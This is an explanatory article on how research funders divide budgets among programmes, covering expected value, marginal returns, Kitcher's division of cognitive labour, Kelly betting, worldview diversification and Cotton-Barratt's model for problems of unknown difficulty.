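# Budget Share and Probability of Success in Funding Research Programmes

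## What do a budget share and a probability of success each measure?

Governments, foundations and companies that fund research usually divide a fixed budget among several research programmes. A research programme is a line of work that pursues one approach to a problem. Its budget share is the fraction of the total money, staff or computing that it receives, and its probability of success is the chance that it reaches its goal. A funder may give most of its money to a programme that it does not expect to succeed. Economists, philosophers of science and government review panels have studied how budget share and probability of success relate. The question also comes up in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, where people usually call a research programme an agenda.

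Suppose two invented programmes work on separate problems, and success in either is worth $1 billion. Programme A costs $80 million and has a 10% chance of success. Programme B costs $5 million and has a 50% chance. A is therefore worth $100 million on average, $20 million more than it costs, and B is worth $500 million, a hundred times its cost. A funder with $85 million should pay for both. A then gets 94% of the budget, although B is five times as likely to succeed.

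There is no mistake in that budget. A is expensive, perhaps because it needs a large machine, and B is cheap. If A's price fell to $20 million and its chance stayed at 10%, its share would drop to 80%; at $5 million it would be half. So a share reflects cost as well as promise, and an outsider who saw only the 94% could not tell whether the funder thought A a near certainty or a long shot. (It does matter that the problems are separate. If A and B were independent attempts at the same $1 billion prize, A would add something only where B failed. That is worth $50 million, and A would no longer pay for itself.)

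### Expected value

The averages above are expected values. The expected value of a programme is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₘvₘ

With two outcomes, success worth V and failure worth nothing, this simplifies to pV. A 1% chance of $1 billion then counts the same as a certain $10 million, but some funders will not want to treat those alike. The National Research Council's *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE (Phase One)* (2005) presents a method for judging the energy programmes of the US Department of Energy (DOE). The council's committee had its expert panels list risks and benefits separately, partly so that readers could see which programmes were gambles.

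A programme's expected value also has to be compared with the expected value without it. The National Academies' *Guidance on Prospective Benefits Evaluation*, written for later panels in the same project, uses made-up numbers for a lighting programme to show how. If DOE funds the programme, US industry has a 10% chance of reaching 150 lumens per watt, a 50% chance of reaching 100, and a 40% chance of making no progress. If DOE does not, the chances are 0%, 30% and 70%. The calculation also includes what other countries might achieve and assigns a dollar benefit to each combination of results. The expected benefit is $3,136 million with the programme and $2,323 million without it.

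DOE's funding adds the difference, $813 million. A panel that credited the programme with the whole $3,136 million would overstate its worth by a factor of almost four. The probabilities also need to be compared with and without funding, because industry has a 30% chance of some advance without any help and funding raises that chance to 60%.

### Four chances of success

People may mean different things by a programme's "chance of success". Some mean the chance that the approach is sound, in that the theory behind it is true or the method could work in principle. Others mean the chance that it would succeed if effort were unlimited, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, calls a method's intrinsic prospects. These chances can differ because everyone who tries a sound approach may still fail. For rival theories, Kitcher multiplies two separate probabilities: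 that a theory is true, and that a true theory overcomes its known problems once n scientists are working on it.

A funder more often needs the chance of success at a given budget and date. The 2005 committee defined probability of success this way, as the chance that a programme reaches its stated goals with the money, technical support and management it can expect to have while it runs. It also wanted goals and completion dates clear enough that no one could later dispute whether the programme had met them. The probability of success can vary greatly with the choice of goal. Participants in the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles thought they would probably miss its official goal, a car with many new component attributes, but would very likely produce some valuable technologies.

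This was not a one-off. In the National Research Council's *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE (Phase Two)* (2007), several expert panels put the chance of meeting a programme's technical goals on schedule as very small, and the committee pointed out that such programmes can often still bring significant benefits later or at a lower level of achievement. (Even a full technical success may go unused, so the panels estimated the chance of market adoption separately.)

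Finally, there is the chance that the next unit of money turns failure into success, which is the probability of success with that money minus the probability without it.

A return curve ties most of this together. It is the function that gives a programme's expected result for each level of funding, and Kitcher, who calls it a return function, measures that result as a probability of success. One of his curves has the form

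R(x) = P(1 − e^(−kx))

where x is the effort put in, P is the intrinsic prospects and k is how quickly the method responds to effort. The curve starts at zero, climbs fast and then flattens out towards P without reaching it.

Two more invented programmes, C and D, have $10 million each and follow curves of this shape, with x in millions of dollars. Programme C's approach is 80% likely to be sound, but even if it is, unlimited effort would succeed only half the time, so P is 40%. Its probability of success rises quickly with funding (k = 0.2). Programme D's approach is 60% likely to be sound, and if it is, unlimited effort would succeed nine times in ten, so P is 54%, but its probability of success rises slowly with funding (k = 0.05).

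| Meaning of "chance of success" | Programme C | Programme D | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approach is sound | 80% | 60% | C |
| It would succeed with unlimited effort | 40% | 54% | D |
| It succeeds with $10 million by the deadline | 35% | 21% | C |
| The next $1 million makes the difference | 1.0% | 1.6% | D |

The order of the programmes reverses from each row to the next, so two experts may agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which programme is more promising. If a funder averages their answers, the result has no clear meaning. This problem arises regardless of how well experts can estimate such chances.

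### Where the last dollar goes

The bottom row, marginal value, matters most for dividing money. It is the expected value added by the next unit of resources. If success is worth V, a programme with budget x has expected value V·R(x), and its marginal value is the slope, V·R′(x). Returns are diminishing when each further dollar adds less than the one before, which means the slope falls as x grows (R″(x) < 0).

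Many people who study research funding think that diminishing returns are common. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) reached this conclusion in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in a series of posts on how to prioritise research that expected benefits should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested, which also implies diminishing returns.

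Suppose the last dollar in one programme adds more than the last dollar in another. Then moving a dollar from the weaker use to the stronger one raises the total, and the funder should keep moving money until the gap closes. So at the best division, the last dollar adds the same expected value in every funded programme. The economist Hermann Heinrich Gossen stated the equivalent rule for a person's spending in 1854. *ZEBRA* (2026), a paper on dividing a budget among the phases of a job for language models, gives the condition in full. Write fᵢ(xᵢ) for the expected value of programme i at budget xᵢ. Then

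fᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ for a programme with some money and room for more,

fᵢ′(xᵢ) ≤ λ for a programme with no money,

fᵢ′(xᵢ) ≥ λ for a programme that already has all it can take.

The number λ is the shadow price of the budget, meaning the value of adding one more dollar to it. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) gives a version for options measured in different units. If one more researcher costs three times as much as one more block of computing time, the researcher should add three times as much value.

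Suppose programmes C and D address separate problems, success in each is worth $1 billion, and there is $20 million to divide between them. According to the table, if the money were split evenly, another million would raise D's chance of success more than C's, so D should get more than half. The best division gives C about $8.3 million and D about $11.7 million, at which point another million would raise either programme's chance by about 1.5 percentage points. D then has 58% of the money and a 24% chance of success, while C has 42% of the money and a 32% chance, so the larger share goes to the programme more likely to fail. The gain over an even split is modest in this example, about $5 million on a total expected value of roughly $560 million.

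A programme can have a high average return and a low marginal one. Programme B returned a hundred times its cost, but if $5 million already buys everything B can use, a sixth million adds nothing. For this reason, *Conclusions and Recommendations*, from the National Research Council's 2007 report, rejects the benefit-to-cost ratio as a measure for allocating money among programmes. The committee told DOE to find the marginal benefit of a budget increase for each programme by estimating the outcomes again at a different budget and taking the difference. This takes extra work, but the panels' headline figures could not replace it, because they compared each programme with no programme at all and so did not show which one should get the next dollar.

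Actual budget shares can be far from optimal. *Improving Decision Making for Public R&D Investment in Energy*, which combined experts' estimates with an economic model, found that the division of US energy research funds was very different from the optimal portfolios, with the greatest returns in energy storage and solar photovoltaics. Its estimates of benefits were highly uncertain, so it is better evidence that budget shares did not match returns than a guide to what each share should have been.

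### Why a promising programme can rightly get nothing

A programme should get no money when fᵢ′(0) ≤ λ, a condition that depends on what its first dollar would add, not on its overall chance of success. If the total for C and D is cut from $20 million to $5 million, D's first dollars would raise its chance of success by 2.7 points per million, while C would still be gaining 2.9 points per million even with the whole $5 million. Every dollar should therefore go to C, even though D has the better intrinsic prospects (54% against 40%). D should get money only once the total passes about $5.4 million.

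Kitcher derives the general rule for two methods that respond equally quickly to effort and cannot both deliver the answer. With N workers, the best number to put on the stronger method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

where p₁ and p₂ are the intrinsic prospects. Dividing the workers makes sense only if ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. Otherwise the formula gives n of at least N, and the weaker method gets nobody.

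Say the prospects are 60% and 20%, and k is 0.1 per worker. With ten workers, all ten belong on the stronger method. With twenty, the best split is 15 and 5, and with forty it is 25 and 15. The weaker method's share goes from nothing to a quarter to more than a third, and nobody has changed their mind about either method. (The proportional rule, on which shares should match chances, would keep the ratio at three to one throughout, and here it is right only for the community of twenty.)

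Kitcher discusses the difference between believing a theory and pursuing it. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists had what looked like rigorous proofs that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, including Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift. Kitcher thinks this was better for geology than if everyone had dropped it, and his argument does not depend on drift having looked likely at the time. It can be sensible to give a small share of the budget to a theory that most people reject, and to give nothing to one that most people think has a fair chance.

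All of this leans on diminishing returns, and Kitcher doubts that they always hold. A method may do little until it has a critical mass of workers, then improve quickly, then level off. His formula for such a method, when it needs M workers to reach its full prospects, is

R(n) = P(3n² − 2n³/M) / M² for n below M,

and simply P from there on. Suppose two identical methods each have intrinsic prospects of 40% and each need twenty workers, but only ten are available. Put all ten on one method and the chance of an answer is 20%. Put five on each and it is 12.5%. The last worker adds exactly the same in both methods under the even split, so the equal-marginal-value condition holds, and yet this is the worst division available. The condition reliably picks out the best division only when returns diminish all the way along. With a critical mass, the funder has to compare whole plans, including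 plans that leave one method out.

The 2007 committee saw a similar problem in DOE's combined heat and power programme and its chemicals programme, whose budgets had been falling for years. It thought that a declining budget probably reaches a point below which a programme is no longer viable, but it accepted that there could be other reasons to keep a small programme alive. For instance, the panel on distributed energy believed that the federal programme helped to encourage states to fund similar work.

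## When should a programme's share equal its chance of success?

The proportional rule gave the right split for only one of Kitcher's three communities. It is right at every budget only if the return curve is logarithmic, so that each doubling of the money adds the same amount of expected value. Success must also be worth the same in every programme.

Suppose that several approaches to a problem look possible and exactly one of them is the right one. Write qᵢ for the chance that approach i is right, vᵢ for the value of solving the problem that way, and f(x) for a return curve that all the approaches share. A funder with a fixed budget chooses the amounts x₁, x₂ and so on to make this sum as large as possible:

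q₁v₁f(x₁) + q₂v₂f(x₂) + … + qₙvₙf(xₙ)

Money does not change q. (The chance of success at a given budget could not take its place, because that chance depends on the very shares the funder is trying to choose.)

At the best division of the budget, the last dollar adds the same value in every approach that gets money, so qᵢvᵢf′(xᵢ) = λ for each of them. *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (2022) describes how to reach such a division when looking for a hidden object. The searcher starts with the most attractive places and gradually lowers the threshold for including others until the effort runs out.

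To turn the condition into shares, the funder needs to know how quickly marginal value falls. The simplest assumption is that it falls at a constant rate in percentage terms:

f′(x) = x^(−η)

The number η (eta) is an elasticity. If η is 2, making a budget 1% larger lowers its marginal value by about 2%. Putting this into the condition gives xᵢ = (qᵢvᵢ/λ)^(1/η). Since λ is the same for every approach, it cancels when the amounts become shares:

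share of approach i = (qᵢvᵢ)^(1/η) / [(q₁v₁)^(1/η) + … + (qₙvₙ)^(1/η)]

When η is 1, f is the logarithm and the exponent disappears. If the values are also equal, each share is simply the approach's chance of being right. For any other η the shares come apart from the chances, as they do here for three approaches of equal value:

| η | Effect of doubling an approach's budget | Share at 60% chance | Share at 30% | Share at 10% |
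|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Multiplies the result by 1.87 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | Multiplies the result by 1.41 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | Adds a fixed amount | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | Halves the distance to a ceiling | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| 10 | Removes nearly all of the distance to a ceiling | 36% | 34% | 30% |

As η falls towards zero, the last dollar becomes as useful as the first, so the whole budget goes to the best approach. As η grows, the first dollars spent on each approach produce almost all of the benefit, and the split becomes equal. The elasticity of Kitcher's curves rises with the budget, so his stronger method's share fell as the number of workers grew.

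In this example, the proportional rule wastes fairly little of the budget even when it isn't the best rule. If η is 0.5, a funder who uses 60/30/10 wastes 5%, meaning they could do as well with 5% less money if they divided it perfectly. The waste is about 10% if η is 2, and 23% if there are no diminishing returns. Few people know a research programme's chances well enough for a 5% or 10% loss to matter much. But the waste grows when the chances are further apart. With two approaches at 99% and 1% and an η of 2, the proportional rule wastes 40% of the budget.

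### When programmes differ in more than their chances

Budget shares should match the chances of success only if the approaches are otherwise equal. Suppose the 10% approach would give a solution worth six times as much as the others, perhaps because it would also be cheap to use. With logarithmic returns, the products qᵢvᵢ are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6, and the shares are 40%, 20% and 40%, so the least likely approach gets as much as the most likely one. Similarly, if each doubling of funding adds twice as much in one approach as in another, the more responsive approach's weight doubles.

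The chances also need to add up to 100%, which they do only when exactly one approach is right. Three programmes on separate problems might have chances of 90%, 60% and 30%. If their values are equal and their returns logarithmic, the best shares are 50%, 33% and 17%, which are proportional to the chances but not equal to them.

Logarithmic returns are convenient because splitting an approach in two doesn't change its total share of the budget. Suppose the 60% approach turns out to be two approaches, each with a 30% chance and its own return curve. Under logarithmic returns, the pair still gets 60% of the money. With an η of 2, the share rises from 47% for the single approach to 56% for the pair, so a funder's budget would depend partly on how finely someone had divided the field into programmes.

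A more practical difficulty is that most programmes have already received some money. The logarithmic curve applies to the total an approach has received, including past grants and grants from others, so the proportional rule should be applied to that total rather than only to the new money. Suppose each of the three approaches has received $2 million and the funder has $10 million to add. The total is then $16 million, and a 60/30/10 split would give the approaches $9.6 million, $4.8 million and $1.6 million. The third approach is already past its target, so it should get nothing new, and the funder should give about $7.3 million to the first approach and $2.7 million to the second.

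This matters most for small funders. If each approach has already received $100 million and a donor has $1 million to give, the donor's last dollar to any approach would be worth about as much as the first. The whole $1 million should therefore go to the approach with a 60% chance of success. The donor would have to give that approach $100 million before it made sense to fund the one with a 30% chance.

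### Minimising the time to a solution

Some funders care less about how much they achieve by a deadline than about how soon they get an answer. Suppose that the right approach would take one year if it had the whole budget, and that the funder must fix the shares at the start. With a share s it takes 1/s years, so the expected time to a solution is

q₁/s₁ + q₂/s₂ + … + qₙ/sₙ

Minimising this is the same as maximising the original sum with f(x) = −1/x and equal values. That curve has η = 2, so the best shares are proportional to the square roots of the chances of success.

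*Optimal potentials for diffusive search strategies* (2016) gives the same rule for a searcher who samples places at random with fixed probabilities. The expected number of samples needed to find the target is lowest when each place's sampling probability is proportional to the square root of its chance of holding the target.

For the three approaches above, the times in years are:

| How the funder sets the shares | If the 60% approach is right | If the 30% approach is right | If the 10% approach is right | Expected time |
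|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| In proportion to chances | 1.7 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| In proportion to square roots | 2.1 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 2.7 |

On average, the proportional rule takes as long as an equal split, which ignores the chances altogether. It saves time when the favourite is right, but it gives the 10% approach so little money that one case in ten takes a decade, which cancels the saving. This holds whatever the chances are, because under the proportional rule each term qᵢ/sᵢ equals one. With n approaches the sum is therefore always n, which is also the expected time under an equal split.

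Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, reached the same conclusion about security screening. He found that screening people in proportion to their probability of being a threat is no more efficient than screening at random, even if the authorities know that probability exactly, an assumption that favours profiling. This is because screeners waste effort repeatedly checking the same high-probability but innocent people. Scientific American's *Face Value* gives an example of the better rule, in which someone nine times as likely as the average traveller to be a terrorist should get three times as many screenings.

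The square-root rule depends on the funder being unable to change course. Suppose instead that everyone works on the 60% approach for a year, moves to the 30% approach if that fails, and then to the last one. The expected time is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 years, compared with 2.7 years under the square-root rule. This plan works because a year of failure proves that an approach is wrong, which is seldom true in research. Where a failed year proves little, a funder who drops the most likely approach may be dropping the right one, and fixed shares look less wasteful.

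### Betting in proportion to probability

The proportional rule resembles a well-known rule in gambling. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, studied a gambler who bets repeatedly and reinvests his winnings. He could maximise his expected capital by staking everything on the best bet each time, but he would then eventually go broke with probability one. Kelly instead asked which stakes would make the gambler's capital grow fastest in the long run.

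Take a horse race in which exactly one horse wins. Let pᵢ be the chance that horse i wins, zᵢ the dollars returned for each dollar bet on it, and aᵢ the fraction of the gambler's capital that he stakes on it. If he bets everything, a win by horse i multiplies his capital by aᵢzᵢ. Over many races the logarithm of his capital grows at an average rate per race of

Σ pᵢ log(aᵢzᵢ) = Σ pᵢ log aᵢ + Σ pᵢ log zᵢ

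His stakes affect only the first sum on the right, and that sum is largest when aᵢ = pᵢ. So he should bet on each horse in proportion to its chance of winning and ignore the odds.

*Optimal Investment Policies for the Horse Race Model* (Ferguson and Gilstein, 1985) gives a counterintuitive example in which three outcomes have chances of 10%, 30% and 60% and return $100, $10 and $1.50 for each dollar bet. A gambler who matches his bets to these chances puts 60% of his capital on the third outcome, although a dollar bet there returns only 90 cents on average. He would still bet only 10% on the first outcome if its payment rose from $100 to $1,000. At the original payments, his capital shrinks by a tenth in six races out of ten, triples in three and grows tenfold in one, so in the long run it grows by about 64% a race. Betting everything on the first outcome would have a much higher expected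 return, but a 90% chance of ruining him in the first race.

The result holds only if the odds are good enough for betting everything to be safe. When the track takes a cut, the gambler should usually hold back some of his money, and his stakes no longer match the chances of winning. In another of Ferguson and Gilstein's examples, he keeps 82% of his capital and bets nothing on the favourite, which has a 40% chance of winning but poor odds. They also solve the problem for gamblers who are more or less cautious than Kelly's. When the odds are equal and such a gambler bets everything, his stakes follow the constant-elasticity formula, with η measuring how strongly he dislikes risk.

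In Kelly's betting problem, a gambler should back each horse in proportion to its chance of winning, whatever the horse pays. The payment multiplies the stake inside the logarithm, so a better payment adds a constant that no choice of stakes can change. A research programme's share should also depend on the value of its success, because that value multiplies the programme's whole return curve. If success becomes twice as valuable, every dollar spent on the programme adds twice as much, and its share should rise.

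Kelly's logarithm comes from reinvestment, as he stressed, and not from diminishing returns. Repeated bets multiply the gambler's capital, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. He contrasted this with a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but won't let him reinvest his winnings. That gambler should put the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected return. A foundation that receives the same budget each year, however its last grants turned out, is much closer to this gambler than to one who reinvests, so any case for spreading its money has to come from the return curves. A company that pays for new research out of profits from old research has more reason to follow Kelly.

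### Why matching loses when guessing

People often match probabilities when they shouldn't. Suppose a light flashes red 60% of the time and green 40% of the time, in random order, and someone has to guess each flash. In experiments many people guess red about 60% of the time. They are then right with probability

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

If red comes up 60% of the time, guessing red every time would be right 60% of the time. Guessing each outcome as often as it occurs, which psychologists call probability matching, does worse than always picking the likelier outcome unless the outcomes are equally likely.

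Matching loses here because there are no diminishing returns. The hundredth guess of red is as likely to be right as the first, so there is never a reason to switch to green. This is the limit in which η is zero and everything goes to the best option. The example is therefore a poor argument against spreading money across programmes, unless the last dollar spent on the favourite is as useful as the first. But it weakens one common justification for spreading, which is that an approach thought to have a 40% chance of being right should get 40% of the money. That argument also needs a claim about returns.

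(Guesses can also be useful for what they teach. Thompson sampling, a method that picks each option as often as it is likely to be the best, keeps updating those probabilities as results come in, so the comparison with the light does not settle whether it is a good method.)

### The chance of being the best project

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested a version of the proportional rule in an online discussion, though he was somewhat unsure of the mathematics. In his example, someone has an 80% chance of needing one research project and a 20% chance of needing another. If the value of each project grows with the logarithm of the hours spent on it, the best split of the hours is 80/20. He generalised this into a heuristic that each project should receive resources in proportion to the probability that it is the best one.

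He gave two conditions under which he expected setting a programme's share equal to its chance of success to be at least roughly optimal. Returns should be logarithmic and diminish at about the same rate in every project, and the best project should be several times better than the next best. He thought the second condition usually holds for projects that aim to help others. If the first failed, he expected that a multiplier for each project would correct the ratio.

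Another participant in a later discussion replied that, on one natural reading, the claim is false. If a funder wants to maximise expected value, and money given to one project does not affect another, then only each project's expected value at each level of funding matters, not how likely it is to be the best. The participant gave the example of long-shot projects with identical expected values, one of which is ten times as likely to succeed as all the others combined. The heuristic would give that project about 91% of the money, because if anything succeeds it will probably be that one. But since the expected values are equal, its successes must be worth less, and the best division is an even split.

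An example with two projects shows how large the error can be. Project A is certain to be worth 1 at a standard level of funding. Project B has a 10% chance of being worth 20 and is otherwise worth nothing. Both have logarithmic returns to money. Kokotajlo's second condition holds, since whichever project turns out best will be at least twenty times better than the other. A has a 90% chance of being the best project, so a funder following the heuristic gives it 90% of the money. But A's expected value is 1 and B's is 2, so the best division is one third to A and two thirds to B. With that division, a funder could achieve the same expected value as the heuristic does with 39% of the budget.

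The 80/20 example was right because it assumed that the two projects would be equally valuable if needed. Where most of the value comes from whichever project turns out best, a project's expected value is roughly

(chance of being the best) × (value if it is the best)

The heuristic uses only the first of the two factors. For A and B the products of both factors are 0.9 and 2, which gives B 69% of the money, close to the correct two thirds. The heuristic works when the programmes would be about equally valuable if they succeeded, as rival routes to the same vaccine might be. It fails when one of them is unlikely to succeed but would be worth much more if it did. In AI safety and other fields where people disagree about how much a success would be worth, it's safer to estimate each programme's share of the total expected value, which under logarithmic returns is also its best share of the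 budget.

### Aims without a common unit

The arguments so far depend on a funder being able to measure the value of every programme on one scale. Some funders doubt they can, and this gives a different reason for proportional shares.

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky described the problem facing a large foundation he had helped to start. By its estimates, $100 given to the best malaria charity saved about a year of human life, while campaigns against caging hens gained the equivalent of a year of a hen's life for about one cent. The campaigns did 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen's year counts as much as a human's, but none if hens don't suffer in a way that matters morally. Karnofsky used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, and he proposed putting significant money behind each worldview that the foundation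 found plausible.

Part of his case needs no new idea about value. He guessed that, at the scale on which the foundation worked, giving ten times as much to a cause would achieve only about twice as much good. Suppose one of ten worldviews looks five times as good as each of the others. Putting all the money into that one achieves 10 units of good, where one unit is what an ordinary worldview achieves with a tenth of the budget. An even split achieves 5 + 9 = 14. His guess about returns corresponds to an η of about 0.7, for which the constant-elasticity formula gives the best worldview 53% of the money and each of the others about 5%. This achieves 15.7 units. So the foundation should fund all ten worldviews but give the best one a larger share.

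The same formula shows how fragile this argument is. If one worldview has a 10% chance of being 10,000 times as good as another, its expected value is at least 1,000 times as high. With an η of 0.7, it should get nearly 20,000 times as much money. Karnofsky accepted that the argument holds only for worldviews with fairly similar expected values, and that a difference of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. He thought the plausible worldviews had roughly similar expected values once he allowed for doubts about the whole method of calculation. The main objection to worldview diversification as a way of maximising expected value is that it depends on this judgement being right, and the foundation's own figures for hens and humans seem to contradict it.

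In his other argument, each worldview belongs to a different person, and these people have to agree on how to use their money before they know how much each of them will have. They might agree that anyone who ends up very rich should pay for some of the others' causes as well as their own. By Karnofsky's guess about returns, a rich person who kept only a tenth of the money for their own cause would still achieve half as much for it as if they had spent everything on it, and the others would gain a great deal. People could accept this bargain without comparing the worldviews, so they wouldn't have to agree on how many hens are worth one human.

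Choosing a common unit is hard for reasons beyond a lack of data. Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's foundation, returned to the problem in 2018 with two ways of averaging over moral views. Suppose a funder gives 50% credence to the view that a chicken counts for 1% as much as a human and 50% to the view that it counts for nothing. If the funder measures everything in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, so one human is worth 200 chickens. If the funder measures everything in chickens instead, one human is worth 100 chickens on the first view and some enormous number on the second. Even if that number is only a million, the average is about 500,000 chickens. With the same credences, a grant that helps 300,000 chickens therefore beats one that helps 1,000 humans under the first method and loses badly under the second. The foundation found the first method more intuitive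 but saw no clear principle for choosing between them.

A funder unsure which moral view is right can divide its budget among the views in proportion to its credence in each. A view with 60% credence gets 60% of the budget, whatever the return curves look like. The funder doesn't have to compare a hen with a human, because each share is spent according to its own view. Splitting a view into two versions doesn't change their combined share, whereas it would increase that share if every view got an equal amount. The rule rests on an idea of fairness between values, which is not a reason to divide money by chance of success among programmes with the same aim, whose results the funder can compare.

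Open Philanthropy did not fully adopt this rule. It planned to divide its capital into buckets, each with its own standards for judging grants, and to treat credence as one consideration among several. It expected to put at least 50% into work aimed at the long-term future and something like 10% into straightforward charity, but it did not derive these figures from a formula. Karnofsky had admitted in 2016 that the foundation had not worked out in detail how to set the shares.

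The main objection to setting shares by credence alone is that this ignores what each view could do with the money. Open Philanthropy wanted to give a worldview more money when it had outstanding opportunities by its own standards. Suppose a funder has $100 million and gives 10% credence to a view on which one $30 million project would be extraordinarily valuable. If shares match credences, that view gets only $10 million and the project isn't funded, even if the last $20 million spent on the other views achieves very little by their own standards. If different people held these views, the majority could give up $20 million now in return for a larger part of next year's budget, and both sides would be better off. Open Philanthropy considered modelling worldviews as parties that could make such deals. Credences would then determine only each side's starting share, and the final shares would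 depend on what each side could fund.

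## How can work on a problem of unknown difficulty be valued?

To set budget shares by marginal value, a funder needs a return curve for each programme. But for many research problems, nobody knows how much work a solution would take to within a factor of ten. In posts from 2014 and 2015, Cotton-Barratt worked out what a funder can still conclude about such problems. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and settling the Goldbach conjecture, an old unsolved problem about prime numbers. Giving every child a laptop is hard too, but people could estimate its cost fairly well, so it needs no special method.

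### The threshold model

The model assumes that each problem has a difficulty D, measured in total resources. Researchers have nothing until spending reaches D, when they have a complete solution. If the funder knew D, the return curve would be a single step. Since the funder doesn't, the expected return curve is a smooth average over the step's possible positions. An all-or-nothing project can therefore have diminishing expected returns, as a comment on *Concave and convex altruism* points out.

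Cotton-Barratt represents ignorance by spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest one y. D is then as likely to lie between $10 million and $20 million as between $10 billion and $20 billion. The chance that total spending of z is enough is

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose D lies somewhere between $10 million and $100 billion. That range covers four factors of ten, so each has a 25% chance of containing D, and spending $1 billion has a 50% chance of solving the problem.

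Now suppose people have spent the $1 billion without success. D must be higher, so the funder rules out the lower half of the range and doubles the probability of everything that remains. The chance that a further amount Δ solves the problem is

ln((z + Δ)/z) / ln(y/z)

Suppose $1 billion has been spent on a problem without success, and success is certain by the time total spending reaches $100 billion. If the chance of success is spread evenly over the logarithm of total spending, another $1 billion has a ln 2 / ln 100, or about 15%, chance of solving the problem. For a small amount, the chance per dollar is 1/(z ln(y/z)), where z is the amount already spent and y is the upper limit, so the next $1 million has a 0.02% chance.

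If $10 billion had failed instead, the next $10 billion would have a 30% chance of success, but the next $1 million only 0.004%. As more spending fails, the next doubling becomes more likely to succeed, but the chance per dollar falls until spending reaches about $37 billion. It then rises, but only because the model assumes success by $100 billion. A Pareto distribution, which two other researchers had proposed for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI, has no such limit. Its chance per dollar is α/z, where α is a constant that someone has to estimate. Cotton-Barratt thought most people would find it easier to guess an upper limit than to guess α.

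Some problems have no solution. When a reader of the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* raised this, Cotton-Barratt replied that the funder should multiply the value of the work by the current probability that a solution exists. That probability falls with each failure. If it starts at 50%, it drops to one third after the first $1 billion fails, and the next $1 billion has a 5% chance of success rather than 15%.

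The model is only for problems about which people are very ignorant. As a rough test, Cotton-Barratt suggests that before work starts, no factor-of-ten range should have more than a 30% chance of containing D. He gives two cases where the returns would not be logarithmic throughout:

- **A large predictable part.** Suppose that after the uncertain research someone must also build a $1 billion plant. Total spending of $1 billion then has no chance of success, while $1.1 billion has a 25% chance. Returns are zero for a long time and then suddenly high.
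- **A slow method that is sure to work.** Suppose that such a method would cost $10 billion, and the only doubt is whether a cheaper one exists. The 25% chance that D was above $10 billion now sits exactly at $10 billion, so the last dollar needed to reach that sum is worth far more than the one before it.

### What an extra dollar changes

A 15% chance of solving a problem is usually worth much less than 15% of the solution's value, because other people would probably have solved the problem later. In that case the extra money only makes the solution arrive sooner.

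Suppose a field spends $50 million a year and a solution would be worth $1 billion a year. An extra $1 million pays for a fiftieth of a year's work. If the solution was due this year, it arrives about a week sooner, which is worth $20 million. If it was due much later, when the field is spending $500 million a year, the same $1 million saves less than a day and is worth $2 million. Cotton-Barratt averages over the possible years. If pₙ is the chance of a solution in year n, Bₙ the benefit of having it a year earlier and Rₙ the field's spending that year, an extra dollar now is worth

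Σ pₙBₙ/Rₙ

He then adds some simplifying assumptions. Other funders don't react to the extra dollar, the field's spending grows by a constant percentage each year, D follows the threshold model, and a year of benefits has the same present value whenever it comes. The sum becomes roughly

benefit per dollar = pB / (R₀ ln(y/z))

where R₀ is the field's current annual spending and p is the chance of a solution by the time total spending has risen from z to y. The growth rate cancels out. A fast-growing field works through the possible difficulties sooner, but an extra dollar saves less time when later budgets are so large.

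If the field has spent $1 billion so far and D can be anything up to $100 billion, an extra dollar is worth about $4.30. The extra dollar also has a smaller benefit, because other funders can spend a dollar elsewhere once the problem is solved. If spending grows by 5% a year, interest is 3% and their dollar does 80% as much good as the original funder's, this benefit adds about 29 cents. Cotton-Barratt thought the benefit would rarely change an answer by more than a factor of two.

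The assumption that other funders don't react could be wrong in either direction, since new money may attract them to a field or persuade them that it no longer needs theirs. A sole funder instead chooses between spending now and earning interest for a year. With 3% interest and an even chance of success before spending grows a thousandfold, the funder should keep spending until the total is about twice the annual benefit.

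*Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* invited readers to try the formula. Three sets of guesses from the post and its comments give these results:

| Problem | Annual spending | Annual benefit | Chance of success (p) | Growth in total spending (y/z) | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | $5 billion | $1,000 billion | 50% | 100 times | $22 |
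| Winning much freer migration | $5 billion | $2,500 billion | 30% | 400 times | $25 |
| Stopping most ageing in cells | $1 billion | 250 million healthy years | 20% | 300 times | 0.009 healthy years |

These estimates are very rough. Spending on migration could have been anywhere from hundreds of millions of dollars to tens of billions, which by itself could change the answer a hundredfold. The person who made the ageing estimate had earlier reached one about a hundred times better, and suspected that the truth lay in between. A funder could use such numbers to decide what to investigate further, but not to choose between fusion and migration.

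### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had already been comparing causes by three informal standards: importance, or scale (how large a problem was), tractability (how easy it was to make progress on), and neglectedness (how little others were doing about it). In the formula, B represents importance, p/ln(y/z) represents tractability, and 1/R₀ represents neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the three standards, and he took the match as some evidence that they were sound.

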